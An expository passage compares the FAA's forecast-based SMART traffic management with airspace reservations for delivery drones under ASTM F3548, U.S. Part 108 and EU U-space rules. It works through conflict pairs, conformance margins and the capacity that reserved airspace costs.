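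Moving some aircraft out of a crowded sector makes conflicts less likely without anyone having to identify a particular one. Twenty aircraft in a sector form 190 pairs and 15 form 105, so moving a quarter of the traffic removes about 45% of the pairs. If all the pairs were equally likely to conflict, the expected number of conflicts would fall by the same proportion. The aircraft need to go to quieter airspace, because they would form many new pairs in another crowded sector. This is why a national view of traffic is useful.

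That reduction may not last, because the FAA also promises in its fact sheet to create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. If airlines fill the space that SMART frees up, controllers will have as many pairs of aircraft to watch as before. That is acceptable as long as the sectors stay within what controllers can handle, but the FAA would then depend on the forecasts to keep them there, and would need evidence that the forecasts are reliable on the worst days.

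### Reserving airspace for drones

Small delivery drones fly below most other traffic, usually without an air traffic controller. A few companies may have hundreds of them over the same city, too many for controllers to handle one by one. Automated services separate their planned flights before take-off. Because the services' designers could require each drone to follow its plan, they did not need an accurate forecast of every flight.

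The main technical standard is F3548, which the standards organisation ASTM International issued in 2021. It sets out how competing service suppliers, the companies that plan flights on behalf of drone operators, share their plans. A reservation, which the standard calls an operational intent, consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a lower and upper altitude, a start time and an end time. It goes through these steps:

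1. The operator sends a planned flight to its supplier, which turns it into blocks.
2. The supplier asks a shared directory which other suppliers have plans nearby. The directory holds only enough information to point suppliers to each other.
3. The supplier gets the details of those plans directly from the other suppliers and checks whether any block overlaps its own in space and time.
4. If one does, the operator has to change its route or time, unless its flight has priority, as a medical delivery might.
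5. If none does, the supplier registers the plan. The directory rejects it if the supplier has not seen the latest version of every nearby plan, which stops two companies from reserving the same airspace at the same moment.

Once the drone is flying, the supplier checks whether it is still inside its block. If the drone leaves the block, the supplier marks the flight as nonconforming and warns the suppliers of other flights nearby. If the operator can't bring the drone back into its plan, the flight becomes a contingency, and the other operators have to plan around it.

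The standard requires drones to stay inside their blocks for at least 95% of their flying time. A drone on a 20-minute flight can therefore spend one minute outside them, and at 15 metres a second it would cover 900 metres in that time. Operators can keep drones inside their blocks more of the time by reserving more airspace. If a drone's sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, a corridor 40 metres wide contains it about 95% of the time, and one about 66 metres wide contains it 99.9% of the time.

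### Rules and operations in the United States and Europe

In July 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace around Dallas. The companies share their flight plans through traffic services of this kind. The FAA oversees the arrangement, but its controllers do not separate the drones. In August 2025 the agency published proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108. The proposal called for operators to use strategic deconfliction, which means planning flights apart before departure, and conformance monitoring. A companion proposal, Part 146, covered how the FAA would certify the companies that provide the data services.

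The European Union adopted rules for drone traffic services in 2021, and they took effect in January 2023. Under Implementing Regulation 2021/664, a member state can designate a volume of airspace as "U-space", where every drone operator needs an authorisation before each flight. The service provider must not authorise a flight that crosses another authorised flight in space and time. Special operations, such as police flights, have priority, and among flights of equal priority the first to apply gets the airspace. An operator that can't stay within the deviations its authorisation allows has to request a new one. Conformance monitoring is a separate service, which each state can choose to require. States have been slow to use these powers, and two years after the rules took effect, hardly any U-space airspace was in routine use.

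### Prediction against constraint

SMART's forecasts of what aircraft will probably do are less accurate for times further ahead, but a drone operator's airspace reservation is equally useful however early the operator makes it. If two drones' reserved blocks of airspace do not overlap and both drones stay inside them, they cannot collide. Like a formal proof, this conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions. Two drones in neighbouring blocks can still pass close together at the boundary, so each operator has to include a margin in its own block.

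To support a safety claim about forecasts, engineers have to show how far real flights stray from predictions made hours ahead, in all kinds of weather, whereas for reservations they have to show how often drones leave their blocks and what happens when they do. Every drone flight adds to the evidence on reservations, because the supplier already tracks the drone's position. An operator with 10,000 flights would know fairly precisely how often its drones stay in their blocks, but it would still know little about the rare cases in which a drone loses its navigation or radio link and flies on through other operators' blocks.

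The operator still has to predict its own flight well enough to choose blocks of airspace it can keep to. Suppose a drone will fly 10 kilometres at 15 metres a second, which takes about 11 minutes. The simplest plan is to reserve the whole corridor for the whole flight. A more efficient plan is to split the corridor into ten one-kilometre blocks and reserve each for the 67 seconds the drone needs plus a spare minute. If an unexpected headwind slows the drone to 12 metres a second, it loses about 17 seconds in every kilometre and overstays its fourth block. It then has to fly faster through the air, if its battery allows, or get a revised plan from its supplier, if the airspace is still free.

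### What reservations cost

Reserved airspace is empty most of the time. With the simplest plan in that example, only five flights an hour could use a crossing point on the corridor. Splitting the corridor into blocks raises this to about 28. But a drone takes only about seven seconds to fly through a crossing 100 metres wide, so even the plan with blocks keeps the crossing closed to others for about 18 times as long as the drone occupies it. Smaller blocks and shorter margins would recover some of the capacity, but more drones would leave their blocks.

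Reserving airspace before departure would limit traffic far more for airliners than for small drones, unless airliners flew differently. To contain 95% of the two-hour error in the earlier illustration, a reservation would have to extend 59 miles ahead of and behind the planned position. An aircraft at 450 knots takes nearly 16 minutes to cover those 118 miles, so fewer than four an hour could pass through a crossing at the same altitude. Controllers can fit in many more because they work from current positions and use a 5-mile minimum. Airlines could shorten the reservation by holding each aircraft to a precise time at each point on its route, but the constant throttle changes would waste fuel. Small drones are easier to schedule because they fly short distances, mostly under automatic control, and their operators can delay a launch by a few minutes with little disruption.

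Reservations also keep two aircraft apart only if both have made one. If 90% of the drones in an area take part and paths cross at random, both drones have reservations in only 81% of encounters. If half take part, that falls to 25%. A hobbyist's drone, or a helicopter flying low to a hospital, may have no reservation, and the software can then assign its airspace to another aircraft. Europe requires drones in U-space to use the services, and crewed aircraft there to broadcast their positions unless they are under a controller. Even then, an aircraft whose transmitter stops working will be missing from the data, as the Embraer over Brazil was in 2006.

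SMART can tolerate refusals much better than drone traffic services can. When an airline turns down a reroute, the crowded sector has one more aircraft in it, but a controller who can see that aircraft on the screen still keeps it apart from the rest. Drones at low altitude usually have no controller as a backup, so their operators need some way to detect and avoid aircraft that never filed a plan.
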